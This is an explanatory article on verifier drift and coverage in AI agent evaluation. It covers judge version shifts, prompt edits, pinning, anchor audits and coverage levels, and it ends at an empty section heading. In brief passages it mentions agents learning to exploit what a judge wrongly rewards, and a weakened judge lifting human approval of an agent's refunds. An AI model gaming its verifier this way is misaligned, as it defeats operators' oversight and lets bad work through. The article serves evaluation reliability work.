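# Verifier drift and verifier coverage in long-running AI evaluation

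## What are verifiers, and what do drift and coverage mean?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can work through a task in many steps, such as searching, editing files, changing records and sending messages. A verifier is a program, a second language model or a person that decides whether the agent's work is acceptable. Companies use the success rate calculated from the verifier's verdicts to compare two versions of an agent, or to consider whether to let one work without supervision.

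Two faults can arise when an evaluation runs for months. The verifier's verdicts can change in meaning over time, which is called drift. The verifier may also check only part of what the agent does, which is a gap in coverage. Either fault can make a score misleading even if it is calculated correctly.

The evaluation pipeline consists of the tasks, the agent's runs, the verifiers, the code that reads the verifiers' output, and the reports. Any of these can fail. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models write verifiers, had to drop 35 tasks from the Terminal-Bench suite because the script that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

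Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides verifiers into code, models and people. Code does two rather different jobs, so it is easier to think of four kinds.

- A test suite runs what the agent has made. If the task was to repair a login page that lets people in with an empty password, a test submits an empty password and checks that the page refuses it.
- A state check inspects the system the agent leaves behind. An agent may end its run with the message that it has booked the flight; the check looks for a reservation in the airline's database.
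- A judge is a language model with a prompt or a rubric (a written list of criteria). It might read a customer's refund conversation and decide whether the agent explained the outcome clearly.
- A person can do the same work directly. At micro1, a recruitment firm whose voice agent conducts job interviews, trainers watch recordings and score them for such things as pauses, interruptions and frozen video.

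Code checks are cheap and repeatable, but they tend to fail valid work that takes an unexpected form. Model judges handle varied work better, but their verdicts change from run to run and someone has to calibrate them against human judgments. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another more than you would expect from a "gold standard".

### False acceptance and false rejection

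A verifier can pass bad work (false acceptance) or fail good work (false rejection). In one false rejection, described by Anthropic, a grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". Yin and colleagues describe a banking task in which a model-written verifier failed all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations omitted a harmless query of the customer's dispute history. False acceptance is harder to notice, since nobody complains about a pass. Weak unit tests accept wrong software patches, as *Anchor* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier benchmarks, and state checks accept unintended end states when the task's author has not precisely specified the right one.

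Which error is more common depends on the verifier. Across 19 models, the verifiers that Yin and colleagues collected rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in language-model judges. In that study, 14 models assessed feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and their verdicts were compared with human labels. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. The study covered one task in one domain, and its models are now old, but the asymmetry was very large.

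A single accuracy figure would have hidden this failure, because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid and a judge that approved nearly everything was nearly always right. Accuracy can also hide the opposite failure, where a verifier rejects nearly everything. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a model-written rubric that passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy is 89% on a test set that is 90% flawed, but 52% on a balanced set, which is close to chance. The share of good runs a verifier accepts and the share of bad runs it rejects therefore need separate records.

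### Where drift comes from

Verifier drift is a change over time in how a verifier's verdicts relate to the verdicts it should give. The cause can lie in three places.

The verifier itself may have changed. A judge is usually a model accessed through a vendor's interface, and the vendor can replace the model's weights without announcing it. The team that owns the evaluation can also edit the prompt or the rubric, often to improve them. Asgari and colleagues asked a Claude model to check a hand-written rubric for security reports for ambiguities and gaps. The revised rubrics added requirements that weren't in the task, such as advice on fixing the problems, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

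Human verifiers change too, most obviously when somebody new joins. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 scored recordings of micro1's interviewing agent. A second regular reviewer arrived in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. The two agreed closely on whether the video had frozen but disagreed badly on how long a pause is too long. The agent's raw average score did not improve from March to August, but it rose by 0.53 standard deviations after adjustment for who was scoring. The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's severity held roughly steady and that the mix of interviews stayed comparable. The second assumption is hard to check, but the first reviewer scored every batch, and her scores alone show the same rise.

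The work can also change while the verifier stays the same. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reusable checking programs for agents that operate web services. One instruction asked the agent to assign an item called Plot B3 to a colleague, Rashida, and to preserve its initial status. That status was "Active" when a model wrote the checking program, and one version of the program hard-coded that word. The experimenters then started the same task with the status at "Dormant". The unchanged program failed agents that correctly left the status alone, and passed a run that wrongly set it to "Active". Such failures were uncommon in this experiment, but the changes to the starting state were also small. For one of the two models that wrote the programs, the number of error-free programs fell from 89 of 96 to 83.

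The change can also come from the agent. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) reports that a frozen verifier's agreement with an outside panel fell sharply as an image generator moved away from its starting point during training.

The last possibility is that people have changed their minds about what counts as good. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Its nine participants graded model outputs with a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. Two of them began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. A judge calibrated to their first grades would no longer match their standards. The study is small, but anyone who has marked a stack of essays will recognise the effect. According to the paper, more time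 probably wouldn't settle the criteria for good, because people form them in response to the outputs they see.

The most common term, "judge drift", has two nearly opposite meanings. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses it for a judge that has changed, through a silent version update or an edit to its scoring prompt. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a fixed judge whose agreement with the human policy has fallen because users, application rules or the mix of cases have changed. The difference matters because an anchor set, a fixed batch of human-labelled outputs that the judge rescores at intervals, can reveal a changed judge but not a change in the live cases.

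Two related terms differ from these. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "meta-evaluation drift" to describe models that grade one another and become consistent among themselves while diverging from human judgement. *Anchor* uses "artifact drift" to describe a task's instruction, environment and verifier becoming inconsistent with one another, which can happen when separate stages produce them. "Verifier drift" in the broad sense covers both Li's meaning and that of Kleinkop and colleagues, so the term alone does not identify the cause.

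### Four levels of coverage

Coverage can refer to any of four quantities, and a high figure for one is compatible with a low figure for the rest.

In the broadest sense, coverage means which task classes (groups of similar tasks, such as refunds or bug fixes) have a verifier at all. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) has a benchmark of 99 tasks, but it counts a task towards the strict score only if the task has an explicit expected output or a purpose-built verifier. It reports the remaining tasks separately and gives no credit to an answer merely because it is long or plausible. It also reports the share of tasks covered for each role that tasks play in the benchmark, which ranges from partial to nearly complete. Without that breakdown, a reader could easily assume the strict score reflects all the tasks.

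A verifier may check only some of a task's requirements. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) defines requirement coverage as the fraction of a task's separate requirements that are tied to an executable check. It labels a verifier FULL if it covers every requirement and PARTIAL if it soundly checks some and records the gaps. A task with nothing meaningful to check is BLOCKED, and the agent does not attempt it.

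In a refund task modelled on one in Anthropic's guide, the agent must meet five requirements: verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation, leave the refund processed, and leave the ticket resolved. A state check that reads only the refund and ticket statuses covers two of the five, or 40%, so it would pass an agent that refunded $400 without verifying the customer's identity.

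Coverage also includes the share of runs that are judged at all. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers of its agent-evaluation service score a set percentage of live sessions, and gives 10% as an example. Unjudged sessions are the least worrying kind of gap, because a large enough random sample tells the operator a good deal about the rest. But even judging every session wouldn't catch violations of a requirement that the verifier never checks.

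The easiest level to forget is where the verifier's own accuracy has been measured. In tests by Yin and colleagues, model-written verifiers accepted an average of 79.2% of valid solutions on tasks that required calling the right functions with the right arguments. They accepted 40.2% on software patches and 27.7% on tasks where success depends on the agent's interactions or the final state of a system. Someone who had measured only the function-calling tasks would have greatly overestimated the acceptance rate on the others.

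For the purpose of trusting an agent, verifier coverage is the part of the agent's work that a verifier checks and has been shown to check reliably. Under this definition, drift and coverage overlap. When a fixed judge starts to receive unfamiliar cases, coverage shrinks because nobody has measured the judge's accuracy on those cases, even though the dashboard still shows a verdict for every run.

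### An unchanged agent with a rising score

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 70% of its runs. Its judge passes 95% of the good runs and rejects 90% of the bad ones. The score it reports follows from an equation that Jain and colleagues use:

reported score = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

Here g is the true share of good runs, a is the share of good runs that the judge accepts, and r is the share of bad runs that it rejects. With these numbers the score is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 69.5%. This is very close to the true 70%, partly by luck, because the good runs that the judge fails almost cancel the bad runs that it passes.

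Now let the judge weaken, for any of the reasons above, so that it rejects only 70% of bad runs. The agent stays the same. In 1,000 runs:

| | Judge rejects 90% of bad runs | Judge rejects 70% of bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs accepted (of 700) | 665 | 665 |
| Bad runs accepted (of 300) | 30 | 90 |
| Reported score | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| Bad runs among those accepted | 4.3% | 11.9% |

The score has risen by six points, and the number of bad runs that pass has tripled. The weaker judge could also hide a real decline, because the score would still be 69.5% if the agent's true success rate fell to about 61%.

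These figures are invented, but they are mild compared with those that Jain and colleagues report for most of their judges. A judge at their reported thresholds, passing 96% of good runs and rejecting 25% of bad ones, would give the same agent a score of about 90%, and a quarter of the runs it accepted would be bad. Their study covered feedback on student programs, so those rates should not be assumed to hold for refunds or bookings. An operator who knows both rates for the task at hand can calculate the true success rate from the score, but only while the rates stay constant, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of stability is a strong assumption.

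Suppose the operator has a rule that lets the agent issue refunds without approval once its score reaches 75%. The agent qualifies only under the weakened judge, so human approval is removed just as the judge starts letting through three times as many bad refunds. If an engineer later repairs the judge, the score drops back to 69.5% and the agent loses the permission, even though the verdicts are now more trustworthy. An authority ceiling, which is a limit set by the operator that no score can raise, would limit the damage, but below that ceiling the rule would still move the agent's permissions in the wrong direction both times.

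## How far do scores move when the judge is replaced or its prompt edited?

The six-point rise in the refund example came from a hypothetical change in the judge. Several studies from 2026 measured real changes by having an old judge and its replacement score the same saved outputs, so that only the judge differed. Most of them used research proposals, essays or search results instead of agent runs, so the size of the score changes they found may not apply to agents.

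### A judge as a measuring function

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared three pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. The judges scored proposals from a fixed set of 348, drawn from machine-learning conference submissions that human reviewers had already rated for soundness. The set included 48 anchors: 12 clean proposals, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 were chosen without regard to flaws. The study ran in six stages. Before each stage, Zhang and Yang committed in writing to its prompts, code and analysis, and they logged 17 later amendments.

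They describe a judge as a function that turns a proposal into a score:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of the proposal on each criterion, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is an offset that raises or lowers the judge's scores overall, and g converts the total into a number on the scale.

If only b changes, every proposal's total moves by the same amount and the order stays the same, which Zhang and Yang call a change of origin. If w changes, some proposals swap places, which is a change of order. If g flattens, proposals with quite different totals get the same score, which is a loss of resolution. The equation is only a way to classify these changes. Nobody can observe z or w inside a model, and Zhang and Yang do not claim to have estimated them.

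### What changed in the three pairs

Replacing the Qwen judge with a newer version mostly shifted scores by a roughly constant amount. The newer version was more lenient by 0.31 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.33 on the pool, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of the judges' scores. It also separated clean anchors from flawed ones better.

Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors, but on the pool the difference was only 0.11 and might be zero. The pool average changed little because larger shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 had, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. The change breaks continuity with old scores but is arguably an improvement, because Gemma 4's scores followed the human soundness ratings more closely than any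 other judge's in the study (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the rest).

When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced its predecessor as judge, it gave 93% of the pool the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The model had evidently read the proposals, since it wrote a specific justification for each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed anchors than in clean ones, which its predecessor did not. It failed at converting its assessments into scores. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread, and the same model's scores did not collapse on a separate set of 48 code-review items. Checking that every response contains a valid score and a sensible explanation would not have detected the problem.

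Some of the 59% turnover would probably have occurred without a version change, because a judge that scores the same proposals twice will not pick exactly the same top 30% each time. Mistral-Small 3.1 was especially inconsistent, with 38% of its own selection changing on a second pass. Version 3.2 also produced so many tied scores that its selection depends on how the software breaks ties. In a later analysis in the same paper, restricted to 220 proposals, turnover for the three pairs ranged from 34% to 52%. After subtracting the turnover that each judge shows against itself, Zhang and Yang attribute about 12 percentage points to the version change for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma, even though Gemma's average score hardly changed.

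Zhang and Yang tested whether newer versions of Qwen and Gemma score proposals differently because they know more about the research. They gave the older and newer versions the same short list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, and lists of irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. However, the relevant lists covered only about 5% of the defects that reviewers had verified, so the experiment leaves open whether an expert's briefing would close the gap.

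### Are newer judges stricter?

Zhang and Yang say that people who maintain automated evaluations commonly assume a newer judge will mark harder. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) also tests this assumption. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same company. The table combines these pairs with four that Zhang and Yang tested on the pool of proposals.

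| Old judge → new judge | Material | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Proposals | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | Proposals | Unclear (0.11 stricter) |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | Proposals | 0.45 more lenient, with collapsed scores |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Proposals | 0.73 stricter |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | Essays | 45 points more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | Essays | 133 points stricter |
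| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | Essays | 19 points stricter |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | Essays | 125 points more lenient |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | Essays | 71 points stricter |

Four changes made the judge more lenient, four made it stricter and one was unclear. Consecutive Claude Sonnet releases shifted in opposite directions. Nine hand-picked pairs can't show which direction is more common, but they are enough to reject the rule. The direction also depends on the task, since Qwen became more lenient on proposals but showed no detectable shift on code review.

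These shifts are large enough to distort a trend. If a school had switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years of identical essays, its average score would have fallen by about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. Correlation with human scores, the usual check on a judge, would barely have revealed the drop, because it measures whether the judge ranks essays in a similar order to people and stays the same if the judge takes 100 points off every essay. All 12 of Sunkavalli's judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points.

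### Are newer judges more accurate?

Newer judges are not reliably more accurate either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) used four datasets of human judgments to test two upgrade paths: Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from the Chinese developer MiniMax, M2 to M2.7. After correction for 18 comparisons, only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next was a significant gain, and only on two of the datasets. Successive MiniMax releases differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of those differences was significant. This does not show that the releases are equivalent, since one of the datasets had only 200 examples.

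A new judge can also change many verdicts while its accuracy stays similar. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grade more often than version 3.1, yet 5.7% of query-passage pairs went from right to wrong. The figure was 2.3% from Gemini Flash 3.7 to 3.8 and 28.0% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct verdicts, but accuracy fell too far for that to be possible (from 56% to 36% on one dataset and from 60% to 39% on the other). It only fits as a share of all pairs, in which case the newer model got wrong nearly half of what the older model had got right.

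GPT-5 Mini did badly when it had to give a grade directly, but it was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o Mini when it first rated how well the passage answered a fixed list of questions. Teams therefore can't look up which model is the better judge and have to test models with their own prompts.

Yu and colleagues also examined the errors in the Gemini Flash series. With the question-based prompt, the most common fault was excessive strictness. In a third of the new errors, the model gave no credit to a slightly relevant passage, while in another 14% it gave too much credit for a passing mention. In 18%, it reasoned correctly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning, much as Mistral-Small 3.2 did. These percentages are rough because Gemini 3.8 Flash classified the errors itself and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

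### Why recalibration repairs only a moved origin

Recalibration fits a rule that converts one judge's scores to another's scale, for instance by adding half a point to each. This works when the scale's origin has shifted and every score needs the same kind of correction.

A rule for converting old scores to new ones can't work when the new judge ranks proposals in a different order. Suppose the old judge gives soundness and novelty equal weight. One proposal has 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, another has 4 and 8, and both score 6. A new judge that puts three-quarters of the weight on soundness gives them 7 and 5. The rule has to convert an old 6 to a single number, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two. The problem is worse when the old judge gives nearly everything the same score, because the rule can't recover differences that the scores don't show.

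Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line conversion between the old and new versions' scores on 24 anchors. They decided in advance that it had to remove two-thirds of the average difference on other proposals, and it failed for both Qwen and Gemma. Gemma's failure was partly due to the choice of anchors, which the old version had all scored between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to fit a line. They then refitted the line on random samples from the pool. For Qwen, lines fitted to samples of 40 or 80 typically removed about 80% of the average difference. For Gemma, even samples of 80 met the two-thirds target in only 23% of draws. For both models, a line fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved. So even for Qwen, recalibration can correct most of the average difference but leaves most of the changes to individual scores in place.

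With the pass mark at 600, Amazon's Nova Lite scored Sunkavalli's essays so severely that 56% of them failed despite passing on the human score. Correcting its average with 100 human-scored essays reduced that to 10%, but another 16% then passed despite failing on the human score, so about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the mark. Errors in the human scores, which came from online marking services, account for some of this disagreement but probably not most of it. An operator who lets an agent act alone above a certain score is also using a pass mark.

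### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a short audit before a new judge scores anything important, because each kind of failure needs a different response. Both versions of the judge score the anchors, which takes about 200 calls in total, and the team then asks three questions in order.

1. Has the score collapsed? If more than half of the new judge's scores are the same number, or it barely separates clean anchors from flawed ones (by less than 0.30 standard deviations), the team should withhold it.
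2. Has the order changed by more than chance? If the two versions' rankings agree with each other less than each version agrees with itself on a repeat run, the team should rescore the old outputs with the new judge, or keep the old judge.
3. Has only the origin moved? If the order has held but the versions disagree about acceptance for more than 10% of anchors, the team should recalibrate.

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the three original pairs are a poor test of them. They therefore tried the thresholds on two new pairs. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors by 0.45 standard deviations, and DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro was more lenient than V4 Flash by 0.42. Neither new judge had collapsed, and the two versions disagreed about acceptance on 12.5% of anchors for the GPT pair and 16.7% for the DeepSeek pair, so under the audit's rules both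 pairs needed recalibration. Zhang and Yang then used the GPT pair to score 220 proposals from the pool. The shift there was larger, at 0.73 standard deviations, and disagreement about acceptance rose to 33%. Recalibration cut that disagreement to 19%, but it could not help a team that selects the top 30%, because it preserves the ranking and so leaves the same proposals at the top.

In the new tests, Zhang and Yang had fixed thresholds for collapse and for disagreement about acceptance, but not for the second question, which is about order. On the anchors, the rankings from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed at 0.85 (where 1 is perfect agreement), while the two versions agreed with themselves at 0.89 and 0.92. Taken literally, the rule calls for rescoring, not recalibration. The same is true of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. The test isn't much help in choosing a remedy if it selects the more expensive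 one for every pair. The order question probably needs a margin for how much extra reshuffling is too much.

The audit is more reliable for detecting a collapse. The clean–flawed comparison alone flagged Mistral-Small 3.2 in only about half of the resampled anchor sets, but a judge that gives nine in ten proposals the same score is easy to spot. About 24 anchors were enough for the healthy open-weight judges, as long as each set included both clean and flawed examples. Detecting a simple change in severity also takes few examples. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays, scored by both versions, would usually reveal four of the five shifts in the table, while the 19-point shift in Opus needed about 100.

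The result holds only for the kind of work the anchors represent, as the code-review test showed, so a team needs a separate audit for each task class. An audit is even more important when the new judge is another company's model. In Zhang and Yang's data, between 40% and 77% of the top 30% changed across 12 pairs of judges from different companies.

### Can several votes steady the judge?

A team could try to rely less on any one verdict by asking the judge several times and taking the majority. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three votes is right 78% of the time, and the majority of five is right 84% of the time. Extra votes don't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

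Yang and colleagues found that real judges are much closer to the second case. They measured the correlation between the errors of repeated votes, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, it was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model from 46.3% to 48.2%. (Independent votes would have made a judge that is right less than half the time worse, so this case mainly shows how little repetition changes.)

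Their formula for predicting a jury's accuracy lets the judge's chance of being right, q, vary from one item to the next. It draws q from a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the judge's ordinary accuracy, s = 1/ρ − 1, and ρ is the error correlation. As ρ approaches 1, q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the judge reliably gets an item right or wrong and more votes cannot help. On LLMBar, this formula was typically off by 0.8 percentage points, while assuming independence was typically off by 7.8. Juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

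Yang and colleagues then let pairs of judges debate, which produced much larger changes. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points when a weak judge argued with a strong one. But they could not say how much of that came from the debate. If the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and if it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous vote. The logs did not show how often this had happened. It's to their credit that they report this, and it explains the contents of the minimal audit trail they recommend:

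| What to record | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Number of valid and readable examples, and the treatment of ties | Comparing scores from different sets of cases |
| How often the software could read the verdict, and what it did otherwise | Changes in accuracy that come from the software |
| Results with the two answers swapped, and with padding added | Preferences for position or length |
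| Error correlation as well as the number of votes | Overestimating what a jury adds |
| Raw outputs, readability and verdicts for each round of debate | Crediting debate with a software effect |
| Paired tests, correction for multiple comparisons, and uncertainty | Mistaking noise for a gain |

The swapped-answer check is useful even with a strong judge. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate models, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. The list omits the judge's exact version and prompt, which are the first things to check when trying to explain a jump in scores.

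### Editing the prompt

Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (Zhu, ICLR 2026 workshop) examines edits that people usually treat as tidying, including some to the prompt for the model doing the task. When that prompt only implied the required three-section format instead of stating it, outputs with a broken format rose from 8 to 34 of 48, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10.

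Other edits changed only the judge's prompt. ChatGPT judged eight saved outputs from Gemini under three versions of its instructions. Under the original version, all eight counted as having a broken format and the average score was 0. Under the second, none did and the average was 8. Under the third, the average was a perfect 10. Eight outputs is a very small sample, and most edits surely have milder effects. These eight appear to be among the 34 that counted as broken earlier, so a harsh judge prompt may also partly explain that earlier result.

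Smaller edits have smaller but noticeable effects. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts that asked for the same decision in different words, using two judges and 10 questions. The answer a judge preferred in most of 20 trials changed with the wording in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. The repeated trials matter because, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out, a judge may disagree with itself under an identical prompt, and in a single comparison that noise would look like an effect of the new wording.

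*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) provides the closest evidence on agents. It studies judges that check whether an agent called the right tools. For one combination of agent and judge, a prompt that asked about each criterion separately gave 4.8 to 6.5 points more agreement than a free-form prompt. For another combination, it raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks but slightly lowered it on hard ones, so a prompt format that helps one judge may not help another.

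A deliberate edit may also have too little effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for 1,000 health conversations, which should have reversed the verdict on each response. The verdict reversed in only 17% of cases for one model's responses and 32% for another's. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been unclear, but the result suggests that correcting a rubric does not guarantee that the judge will follow it.

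*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) sensibly distinguishes edits that a good judge should withstand (typos, line breaks and synonyms) from edits that create a new measuring instrument (reordering the rubric or reframing the task). The new instrument needs its own reliability test.

### Pinning the judge

The obvious defence is to stop the judge from changing. Companies that sell access to models often offer both a general name, which they can redirect to a newer model at any time, and dated names for specific snapshots, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. Using the dated name is called pinning. Zhu recommends pinning both the model and the judge's prompt, and never averaging scores from different versions.

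Pinning prevents accidental upgrades, but Zhang and Yang note that the vendor can still silently change how it runs the model. They therefore treat their GPT results as descriptive and base their main claims on downloaded models, whose files they could verify. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search and recommendations, acknowledges the same risk for its own judge. Regularly rescoring an anchor set, as Li proposes, can reveal such a change but can't prevent it.

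The software around the model can change too. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured Output Schema Validation Changed Without Notice*, a user reported that a required output format that had worked for weeks began to fail one evening, with the same model version and the same request. This is one person's unconfirmed account, but if it is right, a judge pinned to one model version could have stopped returning verdicts that evening.

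Vendors also retire old models. Between Sunkavalli's work on Portuguese and English essays, Claude Sonnet 4 became a "legacy" model on the platform he was using. All 12 of his test requests to it failed, so he could not get English scores from it. A team in that position has to change judges on the vendor's timetable, and can compare the old and new judges only if it has already saved the old one's scores. Using a model with downloaded weights avoids this, but the team then has to run the model itself.

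A pinned judge also keeps its faults. A team that had stayed with Gemma 3 so that its scores remained comparable over time would have kept using a judge that overrated flawed proposals, even though a better one was available. The work that a pinned judge receives can also still change.

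## How can a judge that has not changed become less accurate?

A pinned judge can still lose accuracy because the outputs it assesses change as the agent improves, takes on new tasks or goes through more training. Sometimes the outputs become unlike those on which the team tested the judge. The problem is more serious when developers train the agent on the judge's verdicts, because the agent then learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

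### Judging the answers of stronger models

*On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a judge trained on weaker models' answers can assess stronger models' answers. The questions were olympiad-style mathematics problems with known solutions. The weaker models, mostly older or smaller, solved about 25% of the problems, and the stronger ones about 45%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. The judge saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

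Three models served as judges, and the researchers trained each in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a judge to imitate correct verdicts and explanations written by GPT-4o. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives it a correct and an incorrect verdict on the same pair and teaches it to prefer the correct one. The third method combines the two. For every combination of model and method, Singh and colleagues trained one judge on about 70,000 pairs of weaker models' answers and another on pairs from stronger models. They then calculated two differences:

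FutureProof = old judge's accuracy on strong answers − old judge's accuracy on weak answers

RefreshAdvantage = new judge's accuracy on strong answers − old judge's accuracy on strong answers

Here the "old" judge was trained on weak answers and the "new" judge on strong answers. The table gives both differences in percentage points, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures for problems that were not in either judge's training data.

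| Judge | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT and DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT and DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Mistral 24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT and DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 |

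Every old judge did worse on the stronger models' answers. That alone doesn't show the judges' training had gone out of date, because the three models used as judges also did worse on strong answers before any judge training, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

RefreshAdvantage is better evidence, since both judges assess the same answers and differ only in what they were trained on. The gains under SFT are small, and with about 2,500 test pairs the smallest could easily be chance. With DPO, alone or combined with SFT, they range from 4.0 to 7.6 points. (The paper's text credits the 7.6 to Mistral 24B with DPO, but its results table has that gain under Ministral 8B with both methods.)

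New problems reduced judges' accuracy as much as new answers did. Nearly every judge that Singh and colleagues tested was less accurate, by as much as 10.2 points, on answers to unseen problems than on fresh answers to problems from the training set. A team that keeps the same agent but adds tasks to its evaluation may therefore also need to retest its judge.

Replacing an old judge with a new one did little harm on the old material. On weak answers, the new judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old ones. An option that takes less computation is to give the old judge extra training on strong answers. Singh and colleagues say that for two of the three models this nearly removed the advantage of training from scratch. Their results table is less encouraging. On unseen problems, the extra training gained 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral and nothing for Ministral.

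These results come from mathematics and judges with at most 24 billion parameters, so the loss may be quite different for a frontier model that reads an agent's long record of actions. The judges also chose between two answers, so the results can't show whether false acceptances or false rejections would grow.

### Prompt repairs that fit earlier cases

A team can revise a judge's prompt, rather than retrain the judge, whenever its verdicts start to differ from people's. Kleinkop and colleagues tested this on streams of 500 turns from online-shopping conversations, which people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. After item 214, the mix of human scores changed abruptly. Software revised the judge's prompt at set points in the stream, using the human scores up to that point, while a comparison judge kept the original prompt.

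Before the change, the repaired prompts were usually far more accurate than the original. Just after it, all 12 combinations of judge and repair method lost some of that advantage. In the streams that began with low-scoring conversations, three of the 12 did worse than the original prompt. One of these three had reduced a Gemma 4 judge's average error to 0.34 points, 59% below the original prompt's. After the change, its error was 1.04 points, 11% above the original's. By the end of the stream, after more repairs, its error was 39% below the original's.

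The paper's figures suggest that the original judge hardly drifted, although the paper presents this as recovery from judge drift. Calculated from the reported percentages, the original prompt's error in these streams stayed at roughly 0.9 with Gemma and fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 with GPT-5.4 nano. The judge became less accurate mainly when it used prompts that the software had revised to suit the earlier cases. Kleinkop and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with overspecialised prompts, though they haven't established the cause. They also cite a January 2026 paper by Commey for the related problem that a prompt change can fix known failures but break cases the judge used to handle well.

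Faster repairs reduced the error. With one repair method, revising the prompt whenever the average error over 20 recent items reached 0.4 gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. But each condition had only three runs, and the software immediately received a human score for every item, which few operators could afford.

### What training does to a verifier's error rates

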